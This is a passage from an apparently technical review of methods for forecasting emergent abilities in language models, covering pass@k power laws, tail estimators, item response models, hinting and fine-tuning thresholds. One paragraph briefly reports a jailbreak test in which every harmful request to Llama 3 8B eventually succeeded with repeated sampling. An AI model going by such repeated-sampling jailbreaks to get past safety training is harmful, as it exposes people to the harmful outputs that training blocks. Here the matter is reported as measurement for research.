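Fitting single items worked better on three of the four tests and worse on Emoji Movie, where the relative error rose from 9% to 19%. The paper's headline figure, the 0.05% deviation in the first row, is partly luck, because even with 1,600 answers to every item, sampling noise alone could shift the HumanEval score by up to 0.8% of its value.

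The forecasts also covered only a short range of compute. The largest model used about 2.5 times the training compute of the next one down, whereas OpenAI extrapolated by a factor of 1,000. On Emoji Movie, a well-known example of emergence, the 2.4-billion-parameter model still scored far below the level where a jump would be visible. With one attempt at each of the 41 items, it would get 0.1 right on average. This is good evidence that tiny pass rates grow regularly over a short range, but it doesn't show that anyone can extend the curve through a jump.

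Later work, including the ByteDance clustering method, used repeated sampling without the stopping rule. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* discusses PassUntil alongside another approach, which forecasts an ability from simpler *proxy tasks* whose scores track it.

### Growth that speeds up

The researchers tested eight BIG-Bench tasks in which the model must copy an odd pattern from four examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of them, log(−log *p*) bent downward from the straight line as models grew, so *α* seemed to increase with size, which they call *accelerated emergence*. On the other three, the smallest models had no successes in 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge whether the line bent.

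The paper proves that the bend can't come from a task needing several steps to all go right, which is a common explanation of emergence. If every step follows the ordinary law, −log *p* for the whole task is a sum of terms *c*ᵢ*N*^(−*α*ᵢ). The terms that shrink fast soon become negligible and the slowest one remains, so growth slows down.

The researchers suggest instead that a model contains several mechanisms for solving the task and that the best one determines its success. A mechanism that starts worse but improves faster would eventually become the best one, and the success rate would then grow faster. A formula with two mechanisms fitted the curves better than the straight line did, but it has twice as many free constants, for at most seven model sizes. The researchers describe their test of the hypothesis as superficial.

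A mixture of easy and hard items can produce the same bend. Suppose 20 items all follow the ordinary law and −log *p* halves with each step up in model size, starting at 1 for one item and at 20 for the other 19. The average pass rate rises from 1.8% to 3.0%, 4.5%, 12%, 32% and 56%. The negative logarithm of this average shrinks by 13%, 11%, 32%, 46% and 49%. This looks like acceleration, even though −log *p* halves at every step for each item. The researchers fitted only the average on these tasks because they expected items written to test one skill to be about equally hard. Plotting the items separately would show whether they are.

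### A power law in the number of attempts

In 2024, researchers began to study repeated sampling in its own right, as a way to get better results from a trained model. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct, averaged over the items. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 answers per item and found large gains even for weak models. On 128 competition problems from MATH, a Pythia model with 160 million parameters went from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma went from 0.02% to 7.1%. Every Pythia model stayed at zero on CodeContests, so 10,000 attempts are not always enough to detect a nonzero success rate.

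For most models and tasks, the curves roughly followed

$$-\log(\text{pass@}k) \approx a\,k^{-b}.$$

This is surprising because the chance of failing a single item on all *k* attempts falls exponentially with *k*. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, that chance is (1 − *p*)^*k*. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed the exponential fall item by item on the same MATH data and traced the power law to the spread of pass rates across items.

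Let *f*(*p*) be the density of pass rates on a benchmark. The expected share of items still unsolved after *k* attempts is

$$I_k = \int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\,dp.$$

Their theorem is that −log(pass@*k*) falls as *k*^(−*b*) for large *k* exactly when *f*(*p*) behaves like *Cp*^(*b*−1) near zero, for some constant *C*. In one direction, the proof runs as follows. When *k* is large, (1 − *p*)^*k* is close to *e*^(−*kp*), which is negligible unless *p* is around 1/*k* or smaller. Only the density near zero therefore matters. Putting in *Cp*^(*b*−1) and substituting *u* = *kp* gives

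$$I_k \approx C\,k^{-b}\int_0^\infty u^{b-1}e^{-u}\,du = C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b},$$

where Γ is the gamma function. Since *I*ₖ is small, −log(1 − *I*ₖ) is nearly *I*ₖ itself. For the converse, the same substitution turns a measured *I*ₖ into a weighted average of *f* at pass rates around 1/*k*. If that average follows a power law at every large *k*, so must the density, as long as it doesn't oscillate wildly near zero and no lump of items sits at exactly zero.

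Two distributions show how much the tail matters. If pass rates are uniform between 0 and 1, then *b* = 1 and exactly 1/(*k* + 1) of the items remain unsolved. A Beta(0.5, 1) distribution has density 0.5*p*^(−0.5), so *b* = 0.5 and pass rates are concentrated near zero. The last column of the table shows a benchmark whose items all have the same pass rate.

| Attempts per item | Unsolved, uniform | Unsolved, Beta(0.5, 1) | Unsolved, every item at 5% |
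|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 95% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 27% | 60% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 2.8% | practically 0 |

(The large-*k* formula gives 8.9% instead of 8.8% for the Beta distribution at 100 attempts.) In the first two cases, the unsolved share is close to the share of items with a pass rate below 1/*k*, which at *k* = 100 is 1% for the uniform benchmark and 10% for the Beta benchmark. Each tenfold increase in attempts thus lets the model solve items with pass rates about ten times lower.

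On the MATH problems, the fitted exponents for seven Pythia models lay between 0.19 and 0.37, which implies an even heavier tail than in the Beta example. Halving −log(pass@*k*) takes 6.5 times as many attempts with *b* = 0.37 and about 36 times as many with *b* = 0.19. But the theorem describes the limit where nearly every item is solved. These models are well short of that limit, so the exponents are only a rough guide to the density near zero.

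A model without such a tail should deviate from the power law, as Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters did in a test of *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety training. Every harmful request in the test succeeded within the available attempts, and the share of failures fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that all benchmarks must have a heavy tail. They suspect the tail arises partly because benchmark makers aim for a spread of difficulty and partly because researchers prefer to report striking patterns.

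### Estimating the tail from fewer samples

Schaeffer and colleagues extrapolated pass@*k* by fitting a distribution to the items' pass rates and calculating pass@*k* from it. An item with no successes has an unknown pass rate below one over the number of samples, so the fitted distribution only has to put the right share of items in that lowest bin. On synthetic data where the true exponent *b* was known, the relative error in its estimate was about ten times smaller than with the more obvious method of plotting pass@*k* for small *k* on logarithmic axes and extending a straight line.

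Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found faults in both methods. The straight line is fitted to points that all come from the same answers, so the points are not independent, and they differ in precision. The line can also predict a pass@*k* above 100%. The binned fit gave too much weight to very low pass rates and underestimated pass@*k* at large *k*. Their own estimator does not use bins and draws on a statistical model from *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024). It assumes that the pass rates follow a Beta(*α*, *β*) distribution and that each item's number of successes is binomial given its pass rate, then chooses the *α* and *β* that make the observed counts most likely.

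They also changed how the evaluator allocates attempts. Each new attempt goes to the item with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the item with the fewest attempts. Easy items soon stop receiving attempts, so most go to the hard ones.

In one synthetic test, 64 items had uniformly distributed pass rates and the evaluator had 256 attempts in total, or four per item on average. These are the typical errors (root mean square) in predicting pass@1,000:

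| Estimator | Equal attempts per item | More attempts on hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Binned fit | 17 points | 5.1 points |
| Direct fit to the counts | 0.41 points | 0.24 points |

The improvement over the binned fit is real, but the test is very easy. A uniform distribution is a special case of the Beta distribution, and the true pass@1,000 is around 99.9%. Always predicting 100% would give an error of about 0.3 points.

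The comparison on real data is more informative. It used 10,000 recorded answers per item from MATH, CodeContests and a set of harmful requests. Each estimator predicted pass@*k* for *k* up to 1,000 from a small subset of these answers. Kazdan and colleagues' predictions were the most accurate across models and datasets, with a squared error more than ten times lower for some models.

Evaluators still can't tell whether an item is very hard or impossible. Kazdan and colleagues give an example in which half the items have a pass rate of 30% and the other half can't be solved. The true pass@*k* levels off at 50%, but with too few attempts on the impossible half, the estimator predicts a higher value. A Beta distribution assigns no probability to a pass rate of exactly zero, so it always implies that the model will eventually solve every item. They also tried a version that does assign some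 probability to zero. However, 10,000 answers per item are too few to check a pass rate much below one in 10,000, so items that hard look the same as impossible ones.

*Item Response Scaling Laws* attacks the problem by borrowing information from other models. In its test-time experiment, 12 language models answered 120 questions from four benchmarks, with up to 2,500 answers per question. Eight models served to estimate the difficulty *z*ⱼ of each question *j*. For each of the other four, the researchers estimated an ability *θ* from 50 answers per question and predicted

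$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[1-\big(1-\sigma(\theta-z_j)\big)^k\Big].$$

Over 100 random splits of the models, the paper's estimate had a lower mean absolute error in −log(pass@*k*) than the traditional estimate for nearly every pair of model and benchmark. The paper plots the differences but doesn't give their values.

The traditional estimate is a weak baseline here because it puts each question's measured pass rate straight into the formula. A question with no successes in 50 attempts therefore counts as unsolvable, however many attempts are allowed. An item response model gives that question a small positive pass rate. The Beta fit would too, so it would have been a stronger baseline. The researchers also removed questions with extremely low pass rates, which are the ones that matter for emergence, and they call the evidence preliminary.

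### Lucky guesses, faulty tests and cost

A correct answer among thousands of attempts may be very weak evidence of ability. Ten random guesses on a four-option question include the right option 94% of the time, so PassUntil leaves out multiple choice. Open answers can also be guessable. PassUntil's developers dropped nine of 50 Emoji Movie items because the film titles were common words such as "it", which a model may write for unrelated reasons. Small and large models had similar pass rates on these nine items. The developers also dropped three date questions that contained their own answer.

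Brown and colleagues checked whether the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was guessing on grade-school math problems from GSM8K by reading 105 of its solutions whose final answers were marked correct. The reasoning was sound in over 90% of them. Even on problems the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 of 15 solutions were sound, one was not, and three were for a problem with a wrong answer key.

That is reassuring for a capable model on easy problems, but it is weak evidence about how the 160-million-parameter Pythia model scored 57% on competition mathematics. Many of those answers are short numbers, and a model that guesses correctly once in 3,000 attempts on average has a 96% chance of being right at least once in 10,000. Guessing probably explains much of that score. It would also help explain why Pythia models score zero on CodeContests, where guessing is very unlikely to produce a working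 program, although Brown and colleagues suspect the cause is a lack of code in the training data.

Faulty items cause the opposite error. They add problems to the tail that a model can't solve however capable it becomes, so a forecaster who counts them as nearly within reach will predict too much improvement. The GSM8K problem with the wrong key was the only one of 128 for which the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 never matched the key in 10,000 attempts. On CodeContests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct.

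The heavy tail also determines how many attempts it takes to sample until the first success. The average number of attempts per item is the sum of the shares of items still unsolved after 0, 1, 2 and more attempts, up to the cap. With a cap of 100,000, the average is about 12 attempts for the uniform distribution and 560 for Beta(0.5, 1).

Drawing many samples takes little compute when answers are short. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on a token. Drawing 10,000 answers of 300 tokens to each of 128 items therefore takes about 0.04% of the compute needed to train the same model on 300 billion tokens. Answers 100 times longer would bring this above 4%. To save money, Brown and colleagues stopped at 250 attempts on software tasks that take the model many steps.

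### How the tail moves as models grow

The distribution of pass rates shows how many items a model solves too rarely for an ordinary test to detect, but not how soon larger models will solve them. Suppose that many items have a pass rate of 0.01%. If each tenfold increase in training compute multiplies pass rates by ten, these items reach 1% after two such increases. If each increase instead halves −log *p*, where *p* is the pass rate, as in the law behind PassUntil, they reach 10%.

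Schaeffer and colleagues' fits for the Pythia models measure this movement on the 128 MATH problems. The last three columns come from the fitted formula and are approximate, especially for one attempt. For the 160-million-parameter model, the formula gives half the measured value.

| Parameters | *a* | *b* | pass@1 | pass@100 | pass@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 8.03 | 0.194 | 0.03% | 4% | 26% |
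| 160 million | 6.59 | 0.280 | 0.14% | 16% | 61% |
| 410 million | 5.52 | 0.286 | 0.40% | 23% | 67% |
| 1 billion | 5.45 | 0.315 | 0.43% | 28% | 74% |
| 2.8 billion | 4.10 | 0.336 | 1.7% | 42% | 83% |
| 6.9 billion | 4.26 | 0.348 | 1.4% | 42% | 84% |
| 12 billion | 4.11 | 0.370 | 1.6% | 47% | 87% |

With one attempt at each problem, the smallest model would answer none correctly and the largest about two, which would look like almost no progress. With 100 attempts at each, the rise from 4% to 47% is clear, even if part of it comes from better guessing.

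Brown and colleagues noticed that when pass@*k* is plotted against *k* on a logarithmic axis, the curves for models of one family have nearly the same shape and differ mainly by a horizontal shift. If they differed only by a shift, moving to a larger model would multiply all low pass rates by the same factor. A small model's pass@100 would then predict the ordinary accuracy of a model whose pass rates are 100 times higher, which would make forecasting fairly simple.

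The fits suggest that the shift is not constant over the whole range of model sizes. By the formula, the 70-million-parameter model needs about 31 attempts to match one attempt by the 12-billion-parameter model, but about 2,500 to match ten. The items with the lowest pass rates gained the most in relative terms, as they would if −log *p* shrank by the same proportion on every item. Under that rule, *b* would also rise. If the share of items with pass rates below *p* is proportional to *p*^*b*, and every pass rate *p* becomes *p*^*λ* with *λ* below 1, the new exponent is *b*/*λ*. A rise from 0.194 to 0.370 would correspond to *λ* ≈ 0.52. This connection is an inference from the two formulas, and seven rough fits can't confirm it.

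The tail also moves somewhat irregularly as models grow. A simple backtest fits straight lines to log *a* and to *b* against the logarithm of model size, using the five smallest models. The lines predict *a* = 3.3 and *b* = 0.40 for the 12-billion-parameter model. These values imply an ordinary accuracy of 3.6%, more than twice the 1.6% from the model's own fit, because progress on single attempts stalled beyond 2.8 billion parameters. The prediction for 10,000 attempts is closer, at 92% instead of 87%. None of the Pythia models reaches a takeoff on MATH, so these data can't show whether the tail keeps moving in the same way once ordinary accuracy begins to climb.

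## Do item-level forecasts beat fits to the aggregate score?

In most studies of these methods, researchers chose their own benchmarks, models and baselines, so we can't rank the methods by their published errors. Some of the tests were also much easier than a real forecast.

### What a fair backtest requires

A backtest should use only what a forecaster would have known. The forecaster has results from models up to some level of compute, doesn't know whether a jump is coming, and must fix the item groups, formulas and filters before seeing results from larger models. Choosing the cutoff after locating the jump, as in Slice-and-Sandwich, breaks this rule. The false-alarm test suggested for that method, which uses many cutoffs on benchmarks that stay near chance over a wide range of compute, would also suit the other methods.

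Every method should get the same data, including any extra data such as 100 answers per item or the scores of a stronger outside model. The baselines should include "no change", which repeats the score of the largest available model and is hard to beat where scores stay flat for a long stretch. A method that splits the items also needs a control that fits the same curves to the same scores without the split.

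The backtest should score the threshold as well as the accuracy. One simple definition of the threshold is the compute at which the expected score *S* first exceeds the chance level *g* by 5 points:

$$C_5 = \min\{C : S(C) \ge g + 0.05\}, \qquad \text{error} = \big|\log_{10}\hat C_5 - \log_{10} C_5\big|.$$

An error of 0.3 means that the forecast was off by a factor of two in compute. Accuracy error can't replace this measure because it depends on where the held-out models fall on the curve. For example, a benchmark's score might follow a sigmoid from 0 to 100% with slope 2 per tenfold increase in compute. A forecast that is late by a factor of two in compute everywhere would then be off by half a percentage point where the true score is 1%, and by 15 points where it is 50%.

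Forecasts from successive cutoffs on one ladder share most of their errors, so twenty of them are much weaker evidence than twenty forecasts from different ladders.

### How well do fits to the total score do?

In 2025, Lourie and colleagues took the 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had tested and classified them by how the score changed as pretraining loss fell. On 18 tasks, the 39% mentioned at the start, the score improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, it got worse with scale, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped. Lourie and colleagues judged completed curves and held out no larger models, so the 39% doesn't measure how often forecasts succeed.

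A task's category also depended on the experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' results but improved cleanly in those of Magnusson and colleagues, who gave more answer options. BoolQ scores looked trendless in Magnusson and colleagues' results because their models covered too narrow a range of loss. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, which of two training datasets did better depended on whether loss was measured on web text or code. A comparison of two forecasting methods therefore has to use the same models, prompts and items for both.

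Ruan and colleagues avoid relying on a single ladder by pooling many model families. Their approach resembles an item response model with whole benchmarks in place of items. Each language model *m* has a short list of capabilities *S*ₘ, and

$$\sigma^{-1}(\text{Acc}_m) \approx \beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha, \qquad S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f.$$

The first equation is the same for all models, but the second has separate constants for each family *f*, because some families get more capability out of the same compute. Ruan and colleagues computed the capabilities from scores on eight standard benchmarks with principal component analysis, which summarizes many correlated scores in a few numbers. Three numbers accounted for about 97% of the variation among 77 models, and the first alone accounted for nearly 80%. Within a family, that first number rose almost linearly with log compute.

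They tested the first equation on four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and Persian-QA. For the last two, they fitted it to 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10^22 FLOPs and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. On all four tasks, capabilities predicted the rise in scores much better than training compute. They also registered their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The predictions held up, which is better evidence than there is for most methods here.

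But this is easier than forecasting a jump in a model that doesn't exist yet. The test models' capabilities came from their own scores on the standard benchmarks. A developer planning a training run would first have to predict those scores from compute, and the published errors don't include the error from that step. A compute cutoff also doesn't guarantee that the models used to fit the forecast are weak when some families are much more efficient than others. After seeing the scores on the arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues lowered the cutoff to a quarter of its original value because so many models below it were already near perfect.

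Zhang and colleagues forecast over time instead of scale. They collected scores of thousands of open models after post-training, the stage after pretraining that teaches a model to follow instructions, for example. They then fitted a sigmoid in log compute that 98% of the models should not exceed. To test the curve, they fitted it to models from one period and checked it on models from the next, within the same range of compute. The share of models below the curve was off by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 when they used a constant instead.

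The 2.2-point error is less precise than it sounds. If it is all in one direction, 4.2% of new models exceed the curve instead of 2%, and the error doesn't measure how far above the curve they are. Still, the curve transferred well on four of the six benchmarks. The clearest exception was the hardest level of MATH, where newer models kept exceeding the curve.

That exception matters for any threshold stated in FLOPs. Between the start and end of the data, the estimated score of the best 13-billion-parameter models rose from 3% to 94% on the same MATH problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Newer models of a given size often train on more data, so part of the gain comes from extra compute. But better training methods can still make an old threshold obsolete, even if it was predicted accurately.

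### Making the same items easier

A forecaster whose small models fail every item can also change the items. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem and colleagues give the models help at an adjustable level *H*, where *H* = 0 is the original benchmark. They do this in three ways:

- *Truncation* puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt. *H* is the share of the solution that the model sees.
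- *Masking* puts the whole solution in the prompt but hides a random share 1 − *H* of its words.
- *Logit mixing* uses a stronger model as a teacher. Before each token, it adds *H* times the teacher's logits (the raw scores that determine the probabilities of the next token) to the small model's own and samples from the result.

They then fit one formula to all the models and hint levels together. With *x* for the logarithm of compute or of parameter count, it is

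$$\text{Acc}(x,H) = \max\Big(F,\; L + (A-L)\,\sigma(\beta_1 x + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\Big).$$

*A* is the ceiling, *L* is the lower limit of the sigmoid, and *F* is a floor that allows for a flat stretch. Setting *H* to zero gives the forecast for the original benchmark.

The formula assumes that help and scale are interchangeable at a fixed rate, so raising *H* by one has the same effect as multiplying scale by 10^(*β*₂/*β*₁). For example, let *A* = 1, *F* = *L* = 0, *β*₁ = 2 and *β*₂ = 6, and let the unhinted score reach 50% at 10^24 FLOPs. Models trained with 10^21 and 10^22 FLOPs then score 0.25% and 1.8% without help, 4.7% and 27% with half the help (*H* = 0.5), and 50% and 88% with all of it (*H* = 1). With only a few hundred items, the unhinted scores are too close to zero to estimate the slope from them. The hinted scores can be used to estimate both the slope and the effect of a hint,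 which together determine the unhinted curve.

The main test used GSM8K and Delphi, an open scaling ladder with 12 levels of compute from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs. Without hints, accuracy stayed near zero up to about 10^22 FLOPs. With masking at *H* = 0.5, every model from 9 × 10^18 FLOPs upward scored above 7%. Using only models trained with at most 10^20 FLOPs, logit mixing predicted the largest model's score of 25.9% to within 3 points. A standard sigmoid fitted to the same models' unhinted scores gave a prediction 13 points too low, and including models of up to 10^22 FLOPs in the fit only reduced the error to 12 points.

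In terms of compute, the sigmoid's miss is less dramatic. If the true curve is a sigmoid from 0 to 100% with a slope between 2 and 3 per tenfold increase, the difference between 13% and 26% is a factor of two to three in compute. The joint formula also implies a takeoff point, where the sigmoid crosses the floor:

$$x^{*} = \frac{1}{\beta_1}\left[\sigma^{-1}\!\left(\frac{F-L}{A-L}\right) - \beta_3\right].$$

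The paper doesn't score this as a forecast. The Delphi ladder could provide only a rough check, because its last two models are a factor of ten apart.

Van Adrichem and colleagues also tested four families of post-trained models on AIME and on 176 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. For these tests, and for a second test on Delphi, they averaged the forecasts from truncation and masking. The averaged forecast was more accurate than the sigmoid for the largest model in 17 of 19 comparisons. The median errors mentioned earlier, 4.3 points with hints and 21 without, cover all the families and benchmarks.

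These results are strong, but the 17 wins are less independent than they look because they come from five pairings of a model family with a benchmark, each repeated with more models in the fit. The researchers chose the pairings for the main results by looking at the scores of whole families, and left out those in which every model scored zero, which would have been a natural test for false alarms. When extrapolating by more than a factor of ten on Delphi, forecasts were much too low with masking alone and much too high with truncation alone. Their average was accurate because the errors cancelled, as they did for the easy and hard groups in Slice-and-Sandwich, but they may not cancel elsewhere.

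The sigmoid is also a poor baseline. In the earlier example with the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, its forecast was off by 88 points, while the hinted forecast was off by 3. Judging by the unhinted scores that van Adrichem and colleagues list for these models, repeating the second-smallest model's score would have been off by about 12. The hinted forecast is still far better, but most of the sigmoid's error in this case comes from a bad fit rather than from the difficulty of the forecast.

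Other baselines in the paper are more informative. One predicts loss first, then predicts accuracy from loss. When fitted to the small models alone, it predicted almost no rise on Delphi and missed by 16 to 24 points. Adding stronger outside models fixed the second step, but the forecasts remained poor with several models held out, because a small error in the predicted loss caused a large error in accuracy. Another baseline used pass@*k* as the hint, counting each doubling of attempts as one unit of help. It generally did better than the sigmoid but worse than truncation and masking together.

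A third comparison shows what a useful hint must do. Suppose the evaluator just replaces the model's answer with the correct one with probability *H*. Accuracy becomes

$$\text{Acc}(H) = H + (1-H)\,\text{Acc}(0),$$

which rises smoothly with *H* but depends only on the unhinted score. All models that score zero without help have the same hinted curve, so the hinted scores contain no new information. Van Adrichem and colleagues prove that no forecast can gain from hints of this kind. A good hint has to help a stronger model more than a weaker one, even when both score zero unaided.

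The number of training seeds made a large difference. Van Adrichem and colleagues averaged three runs at every level of compute below 10^23 FLOPs, and logit mixing then had a mean error of 3.3 points over nine choices of training models. With only the ladder's original runs, one per level, the mean error was 10.2 points. The added runs included two new levels of compute, so the difference may not be due to seeds alone. Still, a developer with one run at each size should expect a less accurate forecast than the headline result suggests.

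The hints need correct solutions. GSM8K comes with them, but much stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, wrote the solutions for AIME and Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers kept only the exam questions for which they could generate a correct solution. The developer of the most capable model would need people to write solutions to problems that no model can solve. Logit mixing also needs a teacher that divides text into the same tokens as the small models. On Qwen2.5, logit mixing made some smaller models score higher than larger ones because the teacher had more influence on models with less confident predictions.

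Hinting could also help item-level methods. The joint formula uses only benchmark averages, but the same data would show how much help a small model needs to solve each item. That could give a finite difficulty to items that no small model solves unaided, which an item response model can't do from failures alone. The estimate would be useful only if models, as they get larger, solve the items that need less help first.

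### Bringing the threshold forward by fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues change the model instead of the item. Fine-tuning on a task moves the upward bend in its score, described at the start, to a higher pretraining loss, which means that weaker models can do the task. With *D* for the number of fine-tuning examples and *ℓ* for the pretraining loss, they model the score as

$$\text{score} = a\,\max\big(E(D)-\ell,\,0\big) + b, \qquad E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + c.$$

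The bend is where the loss equals *E*(*D*). To find where the bend would be without fine-tuning, Snell and colleagues set *D* to the number of worked examples in an ordinary prompt.

They fitted the formula to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and used models of 7 and 13 billion parameters to locate the true bend. The predicted bend was within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) of the true one on all four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of grammatical judgment. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early the forecast would have worked. It worked with models that had 4.3 times less compute than the first model past the bend on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

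This is the only method here whose main test was a prediction of the threshold, but a tolerance of 0.1 nats may be generous. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues predicted that Llama 2 would begin to solve the difficult problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at a loss 0.15 nats below that of its 70-billion-parameter version, which they converted into a model of about 325 billion parameters. At that rate, 0.1 nats corresponds to a factor of nearly three in parameters. Loss falls faster at smaller scales, so 0.1 nats probably corresponded to a smaller factor in the main experiments, and many of the errors were well below 0.1. Even so, guessing that the threshold lies at the last checkpoint might also have passed on CommonsenseQA, where the lead was only a factor of 1.9. Snell and colleagues compared variants of their own formula but didn't include this baseline.

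Measuring scale by pretraining loss works only if models with the same loss have the same abilities. Snell and colleagues found that this held across the three OpenLLaMA sizes, and Lourie and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that it holds more widely as long as the pretraining data stays the same. However, Xu and colleagues found that two learning-rate schedules gave different GSM8K scores at equal loss. A predicted bend may therefore shift if the developer changes the training recipe as well as the scale. The APPS forecast of roughly 250 to 500 billion parameters remains untested because testing it would take a larger model trained on the same data.

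### The methods side by side

The table first lists the methods that work with single items or groups of items. "Hindsight" refers to choices that a forecaster could not have made, or might have made differently, without seeing the larger models.

| Method | Data for the fit | Held-out models | Baseline | Result | Hindsight | Threshold predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slice-and-Sandwich (Wu and Lo) | Option probabilities from models below the threshold | Up to about 30 times the cutoff compute | Sigmoid | Better on plots, no error figures | Cutoff and polynomial degrees | A rise, but no scored threshold |
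| OpenAI's difficulty groups | Pass rates of small models | GPT-4, at least 1,000 times the compute | None | Accurate on most groups, too high on the easiest | None known, registered in advance | No |
| Clustering-On-Difficulty (Xu and colleagues) | Pass rates of eight models, plus an outside model | 27 times the compute | Single curves | Mean error 1.55 points against 3.10, or 2.65 without the outside model | Method revised with the target's scores known | No |
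| *Item Response Scaling Laws* | Option probabilities and calibrated items | 1-billion-parameter models | Two-step fits | Better rankings on four benchmarks, a tie on three, no trend on three | Calibration apparently included models of the target size | No |
| PassUntil | Up to 100,000 answers per item from six models | 2.5 times the compute | Curve through the average | Closer on three of four tests | Some guessable items removed | No |
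| Shared capabilities (Ruan and colleagues) | Benchmark scores of 47 models | 30 larger models, then 20 newer ones | Compute or model size | Lower squared error | Lower cutoff for arithmetic | A rise, but no scored threshold |
| Upper-edge curves (Zhang and colleagues) | Scores from one period | Next period, same range of compute | Constant | Coverage error 2.2 points against 3.6 | Little, because of the split by date | No |
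| Hints (van Adrichem and colleagues) | Small models' scores with and without help | Up to 5,600 times the compute | Sigmoid | Median error 4.3 points against 21 | Choice of family and benchmark | Implied by the formula, not scored |
| Fine-tuning (Snell and colleagues) | Fine-tuned checkpoints of one model | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute | Variants of the formula | Within 0.1 nats on four benchmarks | Formula compared on the same benchmarks | Yes |

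Within single studies, item-level forecasts usually do somewhat better than aggregate fits. The margins are small when the comparison is fair, as with clustering without its outside model. Slice-and-Sandwich comes closest to forecasting emergence from item groups, but it relies most on hindsight.

None of these studies compared its own method with another group's full item-level method on the same items and models. Xu and colleagues came close with a baseline that they describe as following OpenAI and PassUntil. It extrapolated pass rates and had a mean error of 5.02 points, compared with 1.55 for clustering. But it fitted the pass rate of each whole benchmark, without OpenAI's difficulty groups or PassUntil's separate fits to items. Its error was also measured on the pass rate, while the other errors were measured on the ordinary score. Similarly, the pass@*k* comparison on Delphi tests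 repeated sampling against hints, but only on averages.

Researchers could compare the methods directly on Delphi without training new models. Van Adrichem and colleagues drew 64 unhinted answers per problem from each run, for 256 GSM8K problems at all 12 levels of compute, and released their data. Researchers could use these answers to compare forecasts from difficulty groups, clusters, item response models and separate item fits with a no-change forecast, an aggregate fit and the hinted formula. Slice-and-Sandwich would need a multiple-choice benchmark. The test would show how much of each method's advantage remains when every method has the same models, items and cutoffs, but one series of models can't settle the question, and the largest model has only one training run.
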